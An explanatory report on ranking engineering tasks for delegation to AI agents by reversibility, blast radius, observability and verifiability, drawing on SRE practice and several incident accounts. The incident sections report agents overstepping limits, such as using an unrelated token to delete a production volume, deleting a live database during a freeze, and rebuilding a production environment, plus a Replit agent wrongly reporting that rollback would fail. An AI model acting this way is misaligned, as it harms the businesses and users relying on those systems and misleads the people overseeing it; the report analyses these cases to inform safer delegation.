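# Choosing Which Engineering Tasks to Give to AI Agents First: Reversibility, Blast Radius and the Other Criteria

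## What is being decided when an engineering task is handed to an agent?

An AI agent for software engineering is a program that gives a language model tools to open and edit files, run commands, query a database or call a cloud provider's interface. Companies use coding agents to write and repair software, and operations agents to deploy, configure and monitor it. Any organization that adopts agents must decide which tasks they may do alone, which need a person's approval, and which stay with people. Few can decide this for every task at once, so in practice they choose which tasks to consider first.

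*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an agent. It noted that OpenAI stresses the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. A simpler definition from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is enough for deciding what to delegate: an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The tools matter most for this decision because a model without them can only produce text, which somebody else has to act on.

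### How an agent works through a task

An agent works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request, its own standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

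Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same loop in the company's coding agent as three phases: gather context, take action and verify the result. Given the instruction "fix the failing tests", which names no file or command, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again.

That gap between instruction and action is wide in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done), while the agent made about 80% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). An AI classifier attributed the decisions, and the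 sample excludes unattended runs, where the agent's share is presumably larger.

### From ticket to production

Suppose a team has a ticket, an entry in its list of work, to add a like button to a web page. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* uses this example for the first stage of handing work to an agent, in which the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and gives the result to a person to check by hand.

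At that point no user has seen the edit, which sits on a branch, a separate line of work beside the main copy of the code. The developer or the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch into the main copy, and a reviewer reads the differences. If the reviewer approves, someone merges the branch. A pipeline, an automated series of steps, then builds the software, tests it again and deploys it, usually first to staging (a rehearsal copy of the system) and then to production (the live system that users depend on).

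Work can stop at each of these hand-offs, and some of the stops should be compulsory for agents. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points*, a training unit for engineers on its Azure cloud, requires an approval gate before any production deployment started by an agent. It also requires agents to follow the team's existing pull request reviews and branch protection (settings that block unreviewed changes to the main copy) when they alter a production pipeline. Writing the like button and releasing it are therefore separate tasks to delegate, because a mistake on the branch takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while the same mistake in production reaches customers.

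The value of a review step depends on who or what does the reviewing. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in review looking like the problem. Still, the 47% figure is reason enough for a team to check how its own review works before relying on it.

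### The task and the actions inside it

An agent given a task may end up able to do things that nobody wrote in the ticket. Suppose the ticket is "Fix the staging login", which seems harmless because no customer uses staging. If the agent's credential is rejected, it might search the company's files for another that works, and find one that also lets it delete a production database. Something close to this happened at PocketOS. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, an agent doing routine staging work hit a credential mismatch, found a token elsewhere and deleted a data volume.

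A task, the piece of work that a person hands over, differs from an action, which is one step that the agent takes. The ticket describes the task, but the permission scope limits the actions. That scope is everything that the credentials within the agent's reach would let it do, whatever its task, and on a developer's machine it can be very wide. Claude Code can run any command that the user could run in the terminal. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can go back, but Anthropic warns that no such checkpoint exists for actions on databases, remote interfaces and deployments. The undo function therefore covers the edits that the staging ticket called for, but not the deletion, which was outside the ticket.

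Scope also differs between products. Microsoft points out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, runs with the developer's own access in a local session. Its cloud version runs in an isolated environment under a separate identity, so the same ticket could deserve a different rating in each. Scope can differ even within a single agent. The sandbox in Codex, which restricts what commands can access, applies only to the agent's built-in command tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

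Telling the agent to stay in staging gives only limited protection. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code compresses it into a summary, and detailed early instructions can be lost. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that loads at the start of every session. The model can still break a rule in that file, but it can't use a credential without deletion rights to delete anything.

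A low rate of irreversible actions doesn't by itself make a long task safe to hand to an agent, because each additional action is another chance for an irreversible one. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible steps occurred at random at that rate, a task of ten actions would contain at least one about 8% of the time, and a task of 100 actions about 55% of the time. Real irreversible steps surely cluster in certain kinds of work, so these figures illustrate how the risk accumulates but don't predict it for a coding session.

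Tasks need to be ranked by how well they suit an agent, and the actions the agent could take by the damage they could do. A useful task can be assigned early if the agent's credential doesn't permit the dangerous actions. If nobody can narrow the credential, the worst action it permits should count against the task, even if the ticket describes a minor change.

### Four levels of autonomy

Between full control and none there are intermediate steps. Microsoft distinguishes four, and gives engineering examples of each.

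| Autonomy level | What the agent does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Reports findings and changes nothing | Decides whether to act | Explaining why a build failed |
| Suggest | Proposes a specific action and justifies it | Approves or alters the proposal, then carries it out | Proposing a fix to a pipeline |
| Execute on approval | Prepares a plan and waits | Reviews the plan and authorizes each step | Writing changes to cloud infrastructure and applying them outside production |
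| Execute autonomously | Carries out the whole sequence | Sets the scope, monitors outcomes and reads a summary | Writing unit tests, which check small pieces of code, for new functions |

A level applies to a kind of action, so one agent can work at several levels within the same hour. In its "accept edits" setting, for instance, Claude Code changes files without asking but still asks before most other commands. A user can also permanently approve a trusted command, such as the one that runs the tests.

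The autonomy ceiling for a kind of action is the highest level of autonomy an organization's policy allows, and teams may reasonably stay below it. Microsoft calls creating a work item (its term for a ticket) fully reversible, yet lists it under execution on approval. It also expects most daily work to stay at the "inform" and "suggest" levels for the first months, while the team gains confidence and builds the logging needed to audit agents' actions.

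An organization that sets no limit on what an agent may do without approval gets its supplier's default, which can change. In February 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default. Newer versions start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a classifier, a second automated check, reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user.

### Four criteria for setting the ceiling

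Microsoft bases its recommended ceilings on reversibility and blast radius. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) asks three questions about any highly autonomous system: how quickly people will know it has gone wrong, how cleanly they can undo what it did, and what would prove it was right. The second question is about reversibility, so the two lists together give four criteria.

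Reversibility means whether someone can undo an action and, if so, how completely, how fast, and how much work and money it takes. If an agent creates a work item by mistake, a person can just remove it. Microsoft gives deleting a secret from Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys, as an example of an action that nobody can fully undo.

Blast radius is how many systems, users or records a wrong action can harm. Adding a label to a group of cloud resources affects nothing outside that group, but changing where a pipeline publishes its builds may break several release processes that fetch them from the old location.

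Observability is how well people can see, from outside, the state of a system and the effect of an action on it. A faulty change to a busy login page soon produces a burst of errors, while one to a backup script may produce no sign until somebody needs the backup.

Verifiability is whether a check independent of the agent can tell a right result from a wrong one before it takes effect. Osmani makes the counterintuitive point that an agent can have much more autonomy when reworking a payment engine protected by strong tests than when automating documentation that has no agreed source of truth. The comparison is slightly unfair because his payment engine also has reviewer agents and a clean way back to the old version. Even so, he is right that autonomy should depend on the verification available, and a task's name is a poor guide to how much autonomy to give.

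A task can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Anyone can restore the old backup script in a minute, so the change is highly reversible in principle, but nobody will restore it until they know the new one is broken.

### Why the order matters

Agents can now do more than a few kinds of engineering work, so their limits no longer settle which tasks to give them first. The nonprofit evaluator METR holds that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from the same update that leading models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fall short of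 people where the work calls for judgment and has no checkable answer.

The work people delegate is moving closer to live systems. Anthropic found that deploying, configuring, running and monitoring software grew from 14% to 21% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang." Its evidence is how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if capability alone set the limit. Anthropic sells the product and concedes that duration is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, but it still seems plausible that users allow agents less autonomy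 than the agents can handle.

Businesses report similar restraint. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, describes an August survey by the news site VentureBeat. Among organizations that deploy agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes reach production without human review, while 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. The August survey had 140 respondents, and each month's group was different and self-selected, so the increase is less reliable than the general level.

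Some of the overhang may be timidity that will pass, but a capability score alone can't determine what an agent should be permitted to do. According to Anthropic, METR earlier estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, in a test setting where failure had no real consequences. That rate is excellent for a prototype that a developer can throw away, but useless for changing who has access to a production system. Passing a test doesn't guarantee that a feature will work for customers, either. In Plumb's report, 61% of the respondents whose organizations evaluate AI features before release had seen at least one pass internal testing and then cause a failure for customers within the previous year.

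The expected loss from delegating an action is roughly the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. A better model lowers the probability but not the harm. Suppose an agent gets one in 100 unit tests and one in 100 access changes wrong. A reviewer discards the bad test, but the bad access change may let a stranger into the customer database. The agent is equally reliable at both tasks, so which one to delegate first depends only on the harm a mistake would cause.

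## What has gone wrong when coding agents acted on live systems?

Seven incidents involving agents between July 2025 and September 2026 have fairly detailed public records. In six, an agent reportedly deleted something that people depended on, and in the seventh, an Amazon engineer acted on an agent's bad advice. The most useful accounts come from the people who lost data and the companies that hosted it, though both have interests to protect and they sometimes contradict each other.

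### Replit: a deletion during a freeze

Replit is a platform where people build and run software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying it out and posting about it. Fortune reported from his posts that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

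The project was in a "code and action freeze", when nobody should change the production system, and the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval. Neither measure prevented it from changing the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". One of the company's fixes was to separate development and production databases automatically, so presumably nothing had separated them before.

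The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known the recovery options, and he told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged it. Somebody has to check an agent's report on whether its mistake can be undone, like its other output.

Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan and chat but not change anything. This mode limits the agent to the "inform" and "suggest" levels, so it would have enforced the freeze that Lemkin could only ask for.

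### AWS Cost Explorer: a repair by demolition

Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, track their spending with a tool called Cost Explorer. In mid-December 2025, it stopped working in one region. In the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, make changes. Kiro's fix was to "delete and recreate the environment".

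That is a common way to repair a test system, where nobody depends on the old copy. In production, customers lose the service until the rebuild finishes. Employees told the paper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that the engineers had skipped their usual step of asking a second person to approve such a change.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had inquired about it. It had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

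The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the changes or that it deleted the environment. The misconfigured role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro chose to do so as a fix. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same damage, but it hasn't shown that a person would have chosen the same fix.

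The two accounts differ on how long the interruption lasted, which Amazon calls "brief", and on an earlier incident. Employees told the paper that another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer, had been at the center of an outage months earlier. Amazon first said this incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier incident affected only an internal system.

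Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production. However much the agent was to blame, the rule reduces what one engineer can do there alone, with or without an agent.

### Amazon's retail outages: bad advice from an old wiki

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026. In one of them, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account details for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous code deployment.

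The company discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and that somebody had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

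Amazon rejected most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. According to Amazon, none of the incidents involved AI-written code, AWS played no part, and reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false. Amazon also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

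Amazon denies only that AI-written code was the cause, which is narrower than what the note asserted, because an engineer can make an "AI-assisted change" without any AI-written code, as the wiki case shows. The deletion from the note could mean that someone removed an embarrassing fact or corrected a wrong one, and outsiders can't tell which.

The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile, because the Financial Times quotes a document and Amazon flatly denies the rule. Roytburg cites a report by the broadcaster CNBC that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the store. This suggests that Amazon was tightening some controls, though not necessarily for users of AI. Perhaps the note announced a rule that never became policy.

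In Amazon's account, the agent only informed, which is the lowest level of autonomy, and a person took the action. Amazon concedes that its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. Keeping an agent at the "inform" level therefore doesn't limit the blast radius of what people do with its answers. Amazon doesn't identify the outage in its statement, so the six-hour failure may be unrelated to the wiki.

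### PocketOS: one request, nine seconds

An agent doing staging work at PocketOS went on to delete a data volume. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the account of its founder, Jer Crane. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database.

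The agent ran in Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It decided to delete a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers, to fix the credential mismatch it had met in staging. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single deletion request to Railway's API. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and as far as Crane could see, it removed the backups too.

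Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says that he didn't know it could also delete data and that Railway gave no warning. Abdelwahab says the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment. He admits that Railway didn't make this choice obvious when users created a token. Crane therefore seems wrong that tokens couldn't be limited to one environment. But he seems right that Railway didn't limit ordinary tokens by operation, so a token made for web domains could delete any database it had access to.

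A person who deletes a volume through Railway's dashboard has 48 hours to change their mind. The API had no such delay and required no confirmation.

By the next morning, a Saturday, customers were arriving at rental desks that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. In his post that day, he described three months of reservations as gone, but Railway soon recovered them from its off-site disaster backups. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back.

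Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page both date the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026, which fits Crane's own post. Reports differ on when Crane announced the recovery. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, says he announced it on Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows his message dated 27 April. Time zones could explain the gap. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agree that the restoration took 30 minutes from when the two of them got in touch. By then, PocketOS had gone about two days without its recent data.

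When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken its own safety rules. The press treated this as a confession. Live Science cautions that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence for the same reason. The logged request, which neither side disputes, is much better evidence.

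Railway had already seen the problem in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), where a customer asked for any copy of a database from before the evening of 13 April. An employee replied that the API deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Eleven days later, the agent also deleted a volume through the API. After Crane's post, which drew more than 6.8 million views, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay and announced the change to users on 1 May (Railway, 2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

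The delay doesn't protect against every kind of deletion. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer whose own command had erased a production database's contents asked for the same recovery. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards cover volume deletion.

### Three developers and their own machines

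Alexey Grigorev runs the DataTalks.Club courses, whose online platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. On 26 February 2026, he lost the platform while moving a different website to AWS, according to his timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds or removes cloud systems to match a written description and records what it manages in a state file. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of existing systems and began building duplicates.

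Grigorev stopped the run and asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new machine and pointed the agent to it. Grigorev didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates another way. This sounded logical to him, so he let it continue. But the old file described the course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic snapshots.

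He found out when he opened the site and it was down. To get a quick answer, he moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev mentions that he teaches Terraform, so inexperience with the tool doesn't explain the loss. The agent had advised him to keep the new site's setup separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, restores one every night to check that it works, and runs all Terraform commands himself.

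*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how another developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website in July 2026 and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. Prisma's comparison command can use a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma empties before the comparison starts. The agent gave the address of the live database as the shadow, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables, including those that held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

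The agent itself reported the damage within minutes, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July. One report it lists gives early August, which can't be right because Antipov's article appeared on 30 July. A rule against deletion commands might well have allowed this command, since its stated purpose is to compare two structures.

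The September 2026 case has the weakest sourcing. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took it from a Reddit post, since disappeared, in which a developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the loss to a clean-up script that the agent had written, which failed to recognize certain Windows links. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identifies these links as junctions, which make a folder appear in a second place. A script that treats a junction as an ordinary folder can delete the real files behind it. The script also damaged the project's local Git data, the history that a developer would normally use to return to an earlier version. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал».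 Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, also reports the loss of data that could have helped to reverse the changes.

Most of these reports involve Claude, but users of other companies' agents describe similar incidents. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user says OpenAI's Codex wiped about 240 GB from folders he had remapped to a second drive. A user of Google's Antigravity writes in *Critical Bug Report* that the agent erased a whole database while trying to reset an administrator's password.

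### The seven cases on the four criteria

The table's last column names a check that was available or easy to add before the damage happened. Those entries are judgments made with hindsight.

| Case | Reversibility | Blast radius | Time to notice | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Recovered by the user, although the agent had said a rollback would fail | One live database | Not reported | A freeze enforced by permissions |
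| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Service restored, reportedly after 13 hours | One service in one region | Not reported | A second person's approval, normal for such changes |
| Amazon retail, March 2026 (the wiki case) | Not reported separately | Wider than it should have been, by Amazon's account | Not reported | Comparing the advice with current documentation |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Full recovery after about two days, which only the host could perform | One company and the rental businesses that depend on it | Ten minutes at most | Looking up which environment used the volume |
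| Course platform, February 2026 | Full recovery after 24 hours, which only the host could perform | The whole platform and its students | Within about an hour | Reading Terraform's list of planned deletions |
| Database taken for a test one, July 2026 | Partial | One personal website, all 22 tables | Minutes | Comparing the shadow address with the production address |
| Windows junctions, September 2026 | Doubtful, since the local history was damaged too | One project, 48,218 files | Not reported | Listing the files before deleting them |

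These jobs included routine work in staging, a website move, a redesign of some pages and a clean-up. None of them would have looked dangerous on a list of tickets, because most of the danger came from how much the agents were permitted to do.

The reversibility column shows better outcomes than the owners could reasonably have expected. Crane and Grigorev each believed for a day or more that their data might be permanently lost. Their own backups had disappeared with the data, and each recovered it from a copy that he couldn't see and didn't control. Anyone rating those deletions in advance, based on what the owner knew, should have rated them irreversible.

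Quick detection did little good in these cases. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken only nine seconds. Early notice helps when a fault is still spreading, such as a bad release that is reaching more users, but it can't stop a deletion that has already finished.

The checks would have taken little effort, and several only involve comparing one name or address with another before running a command. But someone has to perform them. Grigorev read the agent's announcement of the destroy command and still let it run, which is a reason not to rely on approval alone.

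### What such records leave out

A single case, such as PocketOS, is enough to prove that an agent can find a stray token and use it. But an organization can't work out from such cases how often its own agents would do the same, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Cyera, a company that sells data security, has catalogued 188 cases. That would be one failure in about 5,300 runs if agents had made a million runs, and one in about 5.3 million if they had made a billion. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible doesn't provide a failure rate either, because it includes irreversible actions that did no harm.

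The known cases are also skewed toward those that attracted publicity. The customer who lost a Railway volume around 13 April got a reply in a support thread, while Crane, who lost his through the same API, got millions of readers and a policy change. Large companies seldom disclose their failures voluntarily, and the public knows about the Cost Explorer incident only because employees spoke to a newspaper.

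Deletions are probably overrepresented in the record because dramatic failures make better stories than quiet ones. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, quotes an executive at CodeRabbit about AI-generated code that looked valid but rested on faulty assumptions about the company's systems. The code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the database in production, but the company caught it in time. A similar mistake that slowly corrupted records might have gone unnoticed for months, and its cause could have been hard to trace even then.

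Incident catalogues provide less independent confirmation than the number of reports in them suggests. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for the July case, but only the developer's Reddit post is first-hand, and the other two appear to retell it.

Surveys don't depend on headlines, but they have their own biases. After reading about PocketOS, the programmer Herb Sutter asked his readers whether they had seen agents do harm (Sutter, in *Poll*). People who have seen harm are more likely to answer, and several of them may have the same incident in mind. Plumb reports a VentureBeat figure on AI features that passed internal tests and then failed customers. This figure has a further weakness, because it counts a company that released one feature the same as a company that released a thousand, and so gives no failure rate. It also covers AI features in products, not agents changing live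 systems.

Most of the numbers on AI-written code come from vendors, who usually sell a remedy for the problems they report. Nolan cites CodeRabbit's analysis of 470 open-source pull requests, which found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-authored code as in human-written code. She also cites the security firm Apiiro, which found that developers using AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues. Both figures might be accurate, but they count defects in code, many of which a reviewer or a test would catch, so they are weak evidence of how often such code brings down a service.

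The largest gap is the lack of a human baseline, since people delete production databases too. On 22 May 2026, two months before the July case, a Railway customer reported in *Production Data Loss* (2026) that the same Prisma command, accidentally pointed at a production database, had dropped every table. In describing the incident, the customer mentioned no agent. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the company has an interest in that answer and published no figures to support it. Finding out whether agents are worse would require counting errors per thousand changes for people and agents doing the same work with the same permissions.

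## What did operations teams already know about which changes are safe to automate?

Operations teams were recording what breaks live systems long before coding agents existed, and some of the best-known records are Google's. In 2003, Google put a software engineer in charge of a seven-person team that ran live services. His approach grew into site reliability engineering (SRE), in which engineers write software to do work that administrators used to do by hand.

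### Most outages follow a change

Roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system, according to the *Introduction* to Google's book on site reliability engineering. The chapter gives no data for the figure, but *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of Google's incident reviews from 2010 to 2017, reports a similar share. New versions of a program triggered 37% of the outages, new configurations (the settings a program runs with) triggered 31%, and hardware triggered 2%.

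Configuration changes triggered 31% of outages at Google, nearly as many as new programs did, so it is risky to give agents configuration work first just because the edits are short.

These figures don't give the chance that any particular change will cause an outage, which is far lower. In a later chapter of the SRE book, Google mentions over a thousand changes a day to the systems that one set of automation had to handle, and nearly all of them must have been harmless. People who had to approve every change would spend their days on harmless ones and would probably stop reading them. Google advises automating the work of releasing changes gradually, detecting problems quickly and rolling back safely, which avoids relying on people who get tired or bored when they repeat checks.

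### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Many large organizations sort their changes using ITIL, a body of guidance on managing IT services. Its three types of change differ mainly in who approves them and when. The last column of the table, which is not part of ITIL, gives the closest autonomy level for an agent.

| Type of change | Approval | Example | Closest autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
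| Standard | Once, in advance, for a documented low-risk procedure | Replacing a failed disk | Execute autonomously |
| Normal | Separately for each change, after someone assesses the risk | Moving a database to a new version | Execute on approval |
| Emergency | Quickly, often by a small group, with some of the paperwork afterwards | Closing a security hole that attackers are using | Suggest, or execute on approval |

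A standard change is the closest older equivalent of a task that an agent may do alone, because in both cases somebody approves the type of work before a particular job comes up. The first time, the organization assesses the procedure as thoroughly as any other change. After that, staff can follow it without further approval or assessment unless the procedure changes.

People can abuse the categories by relabelling changes to avoid review. Google describes how operations teams used to require a review before every launch, sometimes with a check for each problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers responded by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which needed no review. An agent can bypass review in the same way without intending to. If the policy allows "configuration updates" without approval, a dangerous change filed under that name won't need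 approval either.

A change can also look routine to everyone involved when it isn't. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, describe an online shop whose orders are either active or cancelled. The shop wants a third status, "expired", for orders that nobody paid for in time. This requires only one new value and a few conditions in the code, which agents can quickly add throughout the system. But a payment may arrive after the order has expired, and older client software may not be able to handle the new value. Someone with authority over payments has to decide what should happen, so this is a normal change even though it looks like a standard one.

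Emergencies are the hardest category to delegate. An agent's speed is most useful in an emergency, but there is also the least time to test its fix. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to alerts. AI Operator repairs minor incidents by itself but needs a person's approval for critical operations. Its repairs mostly come from a catalog of known measures, such as moving traffic away from a faulty group of machines. In effect, Google has approved some standard changes in advance for use in small emergencies.

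### Toil and the wish to automate

Site reliability engineers call the work that teams most want to hand over "toil". It is operational work that is manual, repetitive, automatable and reactive, and it leaves no lasting improvement. Google's *Eliminating Toil* explains that it also grows at least as fast as its source. Closing an alert-generated ticket keeps the service running but won't prevent the same alert next week, and a service with twice as many machines may produce twice as many tickets.

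Google lets its SRE teams spend at most half their time on operational work, which includes tickets, on-call duty and manual tasks. The rest is for engineering, much of which removes the need for the manual work. If a team exceeds the limit, some of the operational work goes back to the developers whose product creates it.

Toil measures how much an organization would gain from automating a task, not how safe automating it would be. Wiping the disks of retired machines is toil because it is manual, repetitive and dull, but nobody can undo it if the list of machines is wrong. A team that gives agents its most tedious work first may therefore also give them some of its most dangerous work.

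### Error budgets

An error budget is the amount of failure that a service's reliability target permits. Google calculates it as one minus the target. A service that aims to be available 99.9% of the time can therefore be down for 0.1% of a 30-day month, or about 43 minutes. A target of 99.99% allows about four minutes.

The team can use those minutes for anything, including risky releases. A release that fails for every user for 20 minutes uses almost half of the monthly budget. If the team first releases to a canary group of 1% of users, and traffic is steady, the same 20-minute failure uses only 0.2 minutes of the budget. Limiting the blast radius of each change lets a team make many more changes with the same budget.

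In Google's example, releases stop for the rest of the quarter once the error budget is gone, though the company admits that developers may not accept this unless management insists. Over a 90-day quarter, a 99.9% target permits about 130 minutes of failure. If an outage in the first week uses 100 of them, a sensible team might start requiring approval for changes that it used to release automatically. If another outage uses the last 30, the team would stop all changes except urgent fixes.

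Papapanagiotou and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. Before an agent acts on Google's production systems, a risk check takes into account the remaining error budget, current incidents, ongoing deployments and the time of day. If the risk is too high, a control program called Actus turns a request for autonomous execution into a request for human approval. The agent's effective autonomy can therefore fall within minutes without anyone rewriting the policy.

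Budgets can also show that a person is too slow for a job. Google's advertising database ran on machines that sometimes had to restart, and each time, staff had to switch the main copy to another machine by hand, which took 30 to 90 minutes. When Google planned to move the database to a system that might relocate it once or twice a week, the team calculated that manual switching would give 99% availability at best. To stay within budget, each switch had to take less than 30 seconds. In 2009 the team finished a program called Decider, which met that limit 95% of the time.

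Error budgets work less well for the kinds of damage seen in the coding agent incidents. The 13 hours that AWS Cost Explorer reportedly lost would use up 18 months of a 99.9% budget in the affected region, so the budget can at least express how bad that outage was. A deleted database doesn't fit into the calculation, because the data is still gone when the budget resets the next month. An organization can reasonably accept a few minutes of downtime in exchange for faster releases, but having 20 minutes left in the budget doesn't justify letting an agent delete backups.

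### What the DORA surveys found

DORA, a research program that now belongs to Google Cloud, surveyed software teams every year from 2014 to 2025. It became known for four measures of how well teams deliver software: how often they deploy, how long a change takes to reach users, how many changes fail, and how quickly the team restores service. It has since added a fifth, the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs.

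DORA's 2019 report has evidence against the most obvious way to control risky changes, which is to have an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, approve them. Respondents whose organizations required this for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that the approvals reduced the share of changes that failed. A survey can't show which came first, since a company with many outages may set up a board because of them. But the result makes sense if board members know less about a change than the team that wrote it. Waiting for a weekly meeting also encourages teams to combine many changes into one large release.

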